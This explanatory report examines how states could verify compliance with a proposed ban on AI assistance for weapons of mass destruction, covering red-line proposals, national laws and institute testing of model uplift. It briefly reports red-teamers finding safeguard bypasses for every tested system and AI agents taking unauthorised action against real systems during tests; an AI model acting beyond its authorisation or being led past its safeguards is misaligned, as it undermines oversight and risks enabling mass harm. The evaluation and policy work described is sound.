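# Verifying that states comply with international bans on AI weapons assistance

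## What a state would have to show, and to whom

Under an international ban on AI weapons assistance, states would forbid AI systems that help people build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The worry is that a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of writing, may come to work like an expert adviser for people who could never have hired one. Verification gives one state grounds to believe that another is keeping an agreement. Older arms control treaties often gave inspectors something to count or weigh, such as missiles or stocks of nuclear material. An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, run on rented computers abroad or train further without any change visible from outside.

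Uplift is how much an AI system adds to someone's ability to make a weapon. Some uplift is trivial, since a textbook or a search engine also helps, so a workable ban needs a threshold above which uplift is considered meaningful and counts as a breach.

### The ban as proposed

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an early list of "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, drew it up in Beijing in March 2024. The list covers self-replication, power seeking, cyberattacks, deception and weapons. The red line on weapons forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical arms.

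The wording leaves several questions for a verifier to settle. "Substantially" implies a threshold, but the scientists gave no figure or baseline. "Actors" covers both a lone amateur and a defence ministry, though the same model might help the amateur greatly and the ministry not at all. "Design", read literally, excludes help with producing or acquiring a nuclear or radiological weapon, which treaty drafters would want to cover.

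The scientists were more definite about enforcement. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They proposed opening global markets only to countries whose regulations passed an international audit against a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Nobody yet knows how to prove mathematically what a large language model cannot do, so in practice developers would have to rely on testing.

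The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. It listed engineered pandemics among the dangers of AI but did not say which red lines the agreement should contain.

As of late November 2026, no binding international ban on AI weapons assistance appears to exist, and no government has announced negotiations that could produce one by the end of the year. In September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for agreed international red lines on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a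 year* (2026). Members of the biological and chemical weapons conventions already promise not to help other states acquire those weapons, but neither treaty mentions AI models, and the biological one has no inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

The political prospects for an agreement are poor. At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Britain hopes to agree a safety "pact" during its coming G20 presidency, with independent verification of developers' risk management among the pact's principles. People familiar with the plan expect a formal global deal to meet resistance from Washington, Beijing or both, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary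 of reporting by Politico. Some specialists also doubt the whole idea, including Lewis (2026), whose *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* calls proposals for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

Related talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, give some idea of the pace to expect. In November scores of countries met in Geneva and agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots" (2026). One campaigner counted this as the fourteenth year of discussion.

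Verification is worth working out before a treaty exists, because governments are unlikely to accept limits on their own models if they cannot tell whether rivals are keeping to the same limits.

### Three claims a state can make

Suppose two rival countries, State A and State B, are bound by a ban. One company in State A offers Model H only through its own servers, where filters block dangerous requests. A second company has released Model O as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. State A's defence ministry runs Model M on a closed network. State B must decide whether State A is complying with the ban, and its own willingness to comply depends on the answer.

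State A could make the capability claim that a model cannot give meaningful uplift, even to a determined user. This is its most attractive option because, if the claim is true, it hardly matters who holds the model or what they intend. Even a thief who stole Model H would gain nothing useful for weapons work. To support the claim, testers need the model with its protections switched off, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to. They need enough time and skill to bring out the most the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. They also need to compare the results with what the same people achieve using ordinary tools, since uplift is the improvement over those tools. A single good counterexample would disprove the claim, and failed attempts to find one can make it more likely but never prove it.

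If the model is too capable, State A can fall back on a safeguard claim, which is that the model could give meaningful uplift but its protections stop users from getting it. The evidence for this claim covers the company's whole operation. Reviewers would want the results of skilled attempts to get past the protections, and an account of every route to the model, including those open to employees and to customers with special permissions. They would also ask how well the company guards the parameters against theft, because a stolen copy comes without the company's filters. An engineer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, so without continued monitoring, reviewers would know little about the state of the protections a few months after checking them.

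The conduct claim is State A's assertion that it has not itself used or supplied AI for weapons work, and that it has stopped others on its territory from doing so. No test of a model can establish this. The evidence is like that used in ordinary arms control: laws and proof that officials enforce them, records of who had access to what, declarations to other states, visits, and what State B's intelligence services find out for themselves. Unlike with the capability claim, motive matters here, because a government that wanted to cheat would control most of the records.

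State A's models call for different claims. For Model H, it can argue from safeguards. That argument won't work for long, if at all, for Model O, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the protections, so only the capability claim would reassure anybody. For Model M, the ministry will resist any outside testing, so State B will have to rely mainly on the conduct claim.

### Why the capability claim is closing for the strongest models

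Until 2025 a state could lean on its companies' assurances that their models added little to what a would-be weapon maker could find elsewhere. Two of the leading American developers then stopped giving that assurance for their best models. Each measures its models against thresholds that it wrote itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets them in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In 2025 the thresholds that bear on weapons were these:

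| Threshold | Whom the model would help | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or, when connected to laboratory tools, completing the whole process without a person |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining such weapons, and deploying them |
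| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially advancing their weapons development |

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was acting as a precaution. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its CBRN-3 threshold, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that combines tighter security for the model's parameters with filters aimed at weapons questions. It kept those protections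 for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

Both companies said they could no longer rule out that their models give meaningful uplift, not that anyone had received it. That doubt is enough to defeat the capability claim, at least under a rule like the one the Beijing scientists proposed, which requires the developer to demonstrate that a line will not be crossed. A state would struggle to assure a rival that there is no uplift when its own leading developer cannot rule it out.

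A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as harmless, so a self-assessment that admits possible danger is more believable than one that denies it. But a company gives up little by being cautious when it can add filters and release the model anyway, and a reputation for caution, or for powerful models, is valuable. The findings are therefore better evidence that it has become hard to claim a model is harmless than that models have become dangerous.

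The claim can still hold for less capable models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the parameters of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, after training a copy specifically to perform as well as possible on biological tasks. It reported that even this copy did not reach its High capability threshold. State A could naturally offer State B a similar finding about Model O. But such findings tend to become harder to make as models improve in general scientific skill, which developers are competing to increase.

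Negotiators could also set the threshold for meaningful uplift near OpenAI's Critical level. Many models that a developer treats as High would then comply with the ban, and State A could again argue that its models are not capable enough to violate it. But the ban would tolerate help to novices, which is a large part of what the proposals are meant to prevent. If negotiators set the threshold near High, the strongest models could comply only through safeguards, and verifiers would have to watch companies and governments continuously.

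### Who judges

The same evidence will satisfy some audiences but not others. State B, as a rival, will assume that State A shows its best side and will give little weight to a certificate from State A's own testers. It will care most about Model M, which it is least likely to see. Evidence that State A could not have staged would sway State B. But State B may also have reasons to stay unconvinced, for instance if it wants an excuse to loosen its own rules.

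A treaty body would have to apply the same standard to every member and give written reasons, so its verdicts would be slower and more cautious than an intelligence service's, but harder to dismiss. The international audit that IDAIS proposed comes closest to this, with loss of market access as the sanction. As the scientists described it, though, the audit would examine whether a country's regulations meet the global standard, so a country with excellent rules could pass while keeping a secret model.

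Allies often have working relationships with the testers and may already share intelligence, so they can accept a summary where a rival would demand the underlying data. Their acceptance will do little to convince State B, which will suspect them of leniency. The public has the least access, since governments will keep the most informative test results secret for fear of teaching people how to make weapons. Model O is an exception. It is the hardest model to control, but independent researchers can download it and test it without asking State A, which makes it the easiest to check in this respect.

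### Verification, confidence-building and the US-China dialogue

A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information between rivals that is meant to reduce suspicion but involves no inspection. A practical way to distinguish it from verification is to ask whether State A could have sent the same message while cheating. If State A writes to State B that its ministry does no weapons work with Model M, the letter is easy to falsify and is a confidence-building measure. It becomes part of verification if State B may then send inspectors or can compare the letter with records that State A does not control. Confidence-building is still useful because it gives officials on both sides names to call and a shared vocabulary, and it creates statements that later evidence can contradict.

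The most prominent current exchange between rivals on AI, between the United States and China, is of this kind. It began in the economic talks before a September 2026 summit in Washington. After a twelve-hour session in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. This is close to the subject of the proposed ban, but it concerns private groups and leaves out what either government might do.

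The summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

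A hotline also runs into the problem of the conduct claim. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either capital "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". The passage appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, where Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

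Testing entered the agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in prepared remarks in New York that Washington expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would let each side see how the other looks for dangerous abilities, which is useful groundwork because two states that test in different ways cannot compare results. It would not oblige either side to reveal what its tests had found in any particular model, or to let the other repeat them.

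After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by WGCU. Asked what a minimal set of safeguards would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report. The one specific result, that humans should take part in major military decisions, concerns a different subject, and VOA found no written statement from the talks that included it. Neither NPR nor VOA reported any agreement on testing models or any exchange of testing methods.

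China's commerce ministry had said in September that the two sides had already held a first session of the AI dialogue and would hold the next before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither outlet describes such a session in its account of Shenzhen.

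## National laws as evidence of compliance

State A's own law is the easiest evidence it can produce for its conduct claim. A statute against AI weapons assistance is public, so State B's lawyers can read it without asking permission. A well-written statute gives officials the powers they need to stop a company from breaking the ban, and using those powers creates documents that others can examine later. A law proves little about a government that wants to cheat, since the government can pass it and ignore it. State B can learn more from the absence of a law, because if State A cannot compel the makers of Model H and Model O to do anything, it can hardly claim to have stopped others on its territory from helping weapon makers.

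### What the weapons treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, leaves its members the most freedom in how they implement it. Article IV requires each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. According to the UN disarmament office's guide *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, the measures depend on each country's circumstances and legal system. The article sets no minimum content for a law and does not require states to report what they have done.

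CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) describes Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention as a promise by members to enforce their promise not to make biological weapons. The article obliges them to hold everyone else on their territory to the same commitment. The duty belongs to the state, so it survives a change of government, and it covers private companies as well as public laboratories.

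States cite their laws as proof of compliance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, supports its statement that China has always met its obligations under the convention by pointing to legislation, including a December 2001 amendment to the criminal law.

National laws against biological weapons can be uneven. A survey of 141 states by VERTIC (2012), a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws, found that a third had made it a crime to use biological weapons and 24% a crime to develop them. Only 21% had a national licensing authority for work with dangerous organisms, but 61% required permission to import or export them. States may have regulated trade more often than laboratories because customs services already existed. Many governments have passed criminal laws on biological weapons since then, so the percentages are out of date. Some of those laws apply only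 to terrorism, though, and would not cover a state's own scientists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more exact. Article VII specifically requires members to pass criminal legislation, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains, and to report what they have done to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. Since 2013, OPCW staff have compared national laws with seven "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical plants to declare. These are definitions, controls on listed chemicals and their trade, prohibited acts, penalties, application of the criminal law to acts abroad, a legal basis for further regulations, and a national authority.

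By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported a law, and the other 27 had either passed none or not reported one, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 members had a law that covered all seven measures. Four years earlier, an OPCW (2021) report had counted 158 members with laws, 118 of them complete. A later OPCW (2025) document reported that each count had risen by two over the latest year. Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, about a third of its members had not shown that they had a complete law.

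These figures come from states' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, including nine of the 27 without a reported law. For members that did not answer, staff generally carried over the previous year's entry. Some governments reported less complete laws than before, which the OPCW attributed partly to poor record-keeping in the capitals. But 159 members have supplied the text of at least some of their measures, so outsiders can check what they report about those measures against the wording.

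Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, whether or not it has joined the treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. The Council has extended the mandate of the committee that monitors implementation until November 2032 (WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022).

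The committee records its findings for each country in a "matrix", a grid in which each field covers one element of the resolution. Its experts draw mainly on the state's own report and add other official information. An "X" means they found evidence of a relevant measure, a question mark means the references may be incomplete or irrelevant, and a blank means they had too little information to judge. The state comments on the draft, and the committee publishes the matrix only if the state consents.

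An "X" in a matrix does not mean that the state has fully met its obligation, and the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* page states that the grids are "not a tool for measuring compliance". They are still useful as an index, because a reviewer who doubts an entry can often look up the law behind it. A similar grid for AI laws would be easy to produce, and governments have two decades of practice with the format. But Resolution 1540 is aimed at non-state actors, so a country could have a complete matrix and still run a secret weapons programme.

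### Current AI laws

Governments passed existing AI laws when there was no international ban to implement, but they would point to several of these laws first if they had to show that they control their AI developers.

| Law | Does it name weapons uplift? | Who must test? | May the state inspect? | Largest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In its preamble; in detail only in a voluntary code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, including access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
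| California, SB 53 | Yes | Large developers assess their own models by a method they publish | No general right | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | Yes, in terms close to California's | Large developers, as in California | No right to test models; a new office handles filings | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI | No; weapons appear in non-binding guidance | Companies offering certain services to the public | Yes: training data, annotation and algorithms | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service | August 2023 |

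The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices does not include help with weapons. The preamble mentions models that make weapons easier to develop, and the binding articles require developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", test them adversarially and reduce the dangers they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds detail to these requirements. Its signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign may show by other means that they comply with the Act.

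The EU AI Act is useful as evidence because the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a company and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A reviewer could therefore ask whether the Commission has used these powers on a specific model, and what it found.

California's SB 53 is worded more like a ban. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and judging uplift requires roughly the same comparison with public sources.

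SB 53 requires less of developers than its definition of these risks might suggest. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing the risks, using thresholds it chooses itself, and must report serious incidents to the state. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes false statements about risk, but the law does not forbid the release of a model that gives meaningful uplift. A developer could comply with SB 53 while releasing a model that the international ban prohibits. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a supervisory office inside the state's financial regulator.

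A treaty would bind the United States, not California or New York, and neither state can regulate the federal government. Federal law already allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation make biological weapons. That offence would cover an engineer who tutored a terrorist group, but not a company that released a dangerously capable model without knowing of any plot.

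China's rules on generative AI apply when it is offered to the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some services must go through a security assessment and a filing procedure before launch, and that regulators may examine how a company trained the underlying model. He said that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service, which leaves it unclear whether the rules cover models like Model O. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued by a Chinese standards committee, asks developers to check safety during training, but it is not binding and does not give outside evaluators a right of access. An earlier edition, from September 2025, listed the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI.

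### Laws in countries without leading developers

Most parties to a ban would be countries where nobody builds the strongest models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), examined what twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted by 30 July 2026. It covers provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI.

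Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings. Existing prohibitions cover what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on weapons assistance needs the opposite emphasis, because officials can enforce a rule about conduct only after someone has misused a model, while a rule about capability lets them intervene before release.

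Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. That seems right for powers of access and incident reporting, which any ban would need whatever its threshold. A testing duty may not be worth much effort in a country with no developer, since the companies it would bind are abroad. A law that lets the country's regulator keep a model off the local market unless the developer provides test results would probably achieve more.

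### Five questions for a reviewer

Someone judging a law as evidence can work through the following questions:

1. Offence: does the law forbid supplying a model that gives meaningful uplift, or only building a weapon with its help? Does it bind officials as well as companies?
2. Duty to test: who must test for weapons uplift, at what point, and who sets the threshold?
3. Power of access: can an official obtain the model with its protections switched off, even if the company objects?
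4. Penalty: can the authority stop a release, and is the fine large enough for the developer to notice?
5. Record of use: how often have officials used these powers, and what happened when they did?

Measured this way, the EU does best on access and penalties, and California does best on naming the danger. California's $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer it covers, while the EU's ceiling is 3%. None of the four laws in the table makes it an offence to supply a model because it gives meaningful uplift, so a government would have to amend any of them before presenting it as carrying out the ban.

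### Good laws and idle authorities

The first four answers come from the text of the statute, so a government can do well on all of them whatever it does in practice. For example, all but one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members have designated a national authority, including at least 26 of the 27 with no reported law. Without such a law, an authority may have no domestic powers.

An AI regulator could be inactive in less visible ways. It might have a broad right to inspect models but lack staff who can test them or secure computers for the tests. Ministers might discourage it from bothering a company they regard as a national champion. CBW Events cites legislatures' lack of time and regulators' lack of money as reasons why biological weapons controls remain incomplete or unenforced. It also notes that companies have supplied illicit weapons networks without the knowledge of authorities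 in their own countries. To outsiders, a regulator that finds no violations because it never looks for them resembles one whose companies all comply.

Prosecutions are a poor measure of enforcement, because even an active authority may have none to report if the ban deters people. The authority's routine work is better evidence. A reviewer would want to know how many models the law covered, how many of those the authority examined, how often it asked for access, how long companies took to provide it, and what they had to change as a result. Staff numbers and budgets also help. Findings against well-connected domestic companies are especially persuasive, since a government has little reason to invent them.

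The UK government reports each year on how it operates its chemical weapons law, most recently in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The report includes the timetable for national declarations to the OPCW, which draw on information from industry, universities and public bodies. AI regulators could publish something similar without revealing what any test found. California has taken a step towards this by requiring its emergency services office to produce an anonymised summary of serious AI incidents each year from 2027.

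But an empty incident report would be hard to interpret. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires companies to report near misses, or counts related incidents together when each is too small to report on its own. State B would do better to start from events it already knows about. In July 2026 two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems during tests. A reviewer could ask the regulators responsible when they learned of these events and what they did next. Some of the incidents may have fallen outside the reporting rules, but a regulator that could explain why would at least show that it had looked into them.

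Visits by international inspectors would put more pressure on an inactive national authority. CBW Events reports the argument that states have more reason to keep accurate records when they expect international inspectors to check them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectors. A working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the convention, but the draft text on national laws that it discussed in August 2025 consisted mostly of encouragement. When its August 2026 session ended, the group had five working days left, in December, to finish the whole package, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

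### State A's law

Suppose State A passes a law on the day it joins the ban. The law, which exempts the armed forces, makes it a crime to offer the public an AI service that gives meaningful uplift. Companies must test their models before launch. The technology ministry may demand access to the models with the protections switched off, and may block a launch or fine a company 3% of its turnover.

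For Model H, the statute does well on the first four questions. Its value to State B depends on how the ministry has enforced it. If the ministry can show that it examined the model, found a weakness in the filters and delayed the launch until the company fixed it, State B has evidence that officials will act against a domestic developer. If the ministry has a staff of three and has never asked any company for a model, the same statute is much weaker evidence.

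A court might decide that the law does not apply to Model O, because its developer published the model's parameters and offers no service. State A could correct this drafting flaw by applying the law's duties to the release of parameters as well as to services. Until it does, the law gives State B no assurance about Model O, even if the ministry enforces it actively.

The exemption puts Model M outside the law altogether. State A could keep the civilian regulator out of the defence ministry and still apply the criminal offence to everyone, including soldiers and officials. Anyone who used Model M for weapons work would then be breaking State A's law, and a colleague could report the crime to a prosecutor.

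## How a national institute tests a model for weapons uplift

State A's ministry may now demand Model H with its protections switched off, but someone still has to test what the model can do. In several countries, a national institute does this. The UK AI Security Institute has published more about its methods than most, and it had studied over 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Developers have since replaced many of those systems, so the report's figures are a better guide to how testing works than to what current models can do.

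### Choosing the threat and the threshold

The question "Can Model H help with weapons?" is too broad to test, so testers need to specify the weapon, the stage of the work and the person seeking help. A novice and a well-funded team of chemists get stuck at different points, and help matters most at those points. Writing these scenarios costs little, but it takes people who know why real weapons programmes failed, and much of that knowledge is secret. The tests will also miss any route to a weapon that none of the testers thought of.

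The result of an uplift test can depend on whom the model is assumed to be helping. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people with a basic technical background, so its newer tests focus on whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. In 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not, but that finding would not show whether the model breached a ban on helping novices.

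Evidence of real misuse should guide whom the institute recruits for its trials. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, a September 2026 report by the company describes several cases in which scientific researchers used its models for that purpose. These cases don't show how much the models helped, but an institute that recruited only novices would leave out the kind of person who has reportedly tried to misuse them.

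The testers should then write down what would count as a breach before they see any results. Otherwise a government that dislikes a high score can find reasons afterwards to discount it. State A's institute might decide that Model H fails if biology graduates who use it are more than twice as likely to complete stand-in tasks as graduates with only the internet. Stand-in tasks are harmless but take skills similar to those used in weapons work. This threshold is a political choice about how much risk to accept, and scientists cannot derive it from the tests.

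### Getting the model

The institute needs Model H in two forms: with its protections off for the capability claim, and exactly as customers use it for the safeguard claim. It also needs a secure way to ask its questions, since a company that can read them learns what worries the government. How much of this an institute can get depends largely on its legal position, which in late 2026 varied widely:

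| Body | Legal basis | How it gets a model | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the science and technology ministry, with no statute of its own | Voluntary agreements | It cannot compel |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, the federal standards agency | Voluntary agreements | It cannot compel |
| EU AI Office | The EU AI Act | Formal requests, with evaluation by its own staff or appointed experts | The European Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |
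| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Interim Measures for generative AI | Security assessment and filing for certain public services | It can act against the service |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No known statutory powers; a network of research institutions | Whatever its members arrange | It cannot compel |

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving AI security and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This mandate is advisory and gives CAISI no right of inspection. CAISI's access dates from agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

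The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers, but the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August, so there is little record of how it responds when a company resists. China's internet regulator has real power over companies, but the published standards for its security assessment deal mainly with forbidden content and do not measure uplift. NIST also does not list China as a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, where the British, American and EU bodies compare methods.

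### Testing the model on its own

Question sets are the cheapest test because experts write the questions once and an institute can then run them on every new model at little cost. The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and the chemists later that year, and by the end of 2025 the best models were scoring up to 60% higher than the specialists.

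A high score does not establish that a model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink gave this reason in *Long-Form Tasks* for developing a more demanding test at the British institute. The model must write complete instructions for a procedure that would take an expert several hours to plan. Their published example is the harmless task of genetically modifying a petunia to resist a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. A second AI model marks the answer ten times from 0 to 10, using criteria written by specialists, and reports the median. An answer that scores below 5 lacks an essential component.

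In late 2024 the automatic marker rated 86% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists then re-marked a small sample of the passing answers and downgraded more than 70% of them. The marker had often passed answers that left out a detail the criteria required, though Pencharz and colleagues were not sure the detail mattered. An institute could therefore move a model below its threshold just by marking more strictly.

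Specialists must write mostly new criteria for each task. Written instructions also leave out the trial and error that takes up much of the effort in a real laboratory. To address part of this problem, the AI Security Institute had people carry out some of the instructions in a laboratory and reported that those instructions were feasible. It also gave models software tools and multi-step jobs to do on their own. In 2025 the models could find the biological data they needed but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

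These scores are lower bounds, because testers can only record what they managed to get the model to do. In the institute's computer security tests, two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points, a relative increase of about half. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with roughly an eighth of the computing budget the original needed. The institute has not published a comparable figure for biology, and it acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. The same help can also improve one model's results more than another's. Access to selected scientific papers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's petunia score by 30% but made little difference to o1-preview's.

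Good elicitation takes skilled engineers weeks, and they have to repeat much of the work for each new model. State B can always object that the testers stopped too early. The institute's best answer would be a log of what the testers tried, how long they spent and how much the last week of work raised the model's scores. If scores were still climbing when the testers stopped, State B would be right to object.

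### Comparing the model with people

A model's score means little until testers know how people do on the same task. On questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the best models in the British tests scored almost 90% higher than specialists, whose average in biology was 44%. Testers have to pay specialists for such comparisons, and the comparisons need to be fair. If a specialist gets an afternoon and the model gets only a few dollars' worth of computing, the result will probably understate the model's ability.

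The most direct test of uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with the internet alone, then compare the groups. In one AI Security Institute study, non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in probability is smaller than the odds may suggest. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three would have succeeded with a model.

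*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a similar effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with a specialist baseline, the novices with models beat specialists who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than novices using them. The volunteers apparently didn't use the models as well as they could have, so a trial like this can underestimate what a more practised user would gain.

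Success on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, some with an AI system and the internet and others with the internet alone. A pilot of that size can show how people use a model but cannot measure uplift precisely. A larger trial of novices found no clear benefit on its main measure. The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weak evidence of uplift, since more motivated volunteers may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

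Trials are slow and expensive, as Pencharz and colleagues point out, and participants sometimes need weeks to complete the task. If State A's institute ran a trial for every model, it would often publish its verdict after the company had moved on to the next one. It could reserve trials for models that score close to the threshold on cheaper tests, and for occasional checks that those tests still predict what people achieve.

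### Testing the safeguards

To check the safeguard claim, testers pose as malicious users, try to get forbidden answers from the finished product and record how much effort it takes. For every system it tested, the AI Security Institute found a method that worked across a range of harmful requests. An expert needed ten minutes to do this for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Protections improved a great deal, but mainly against biological misuse and only at some companies.

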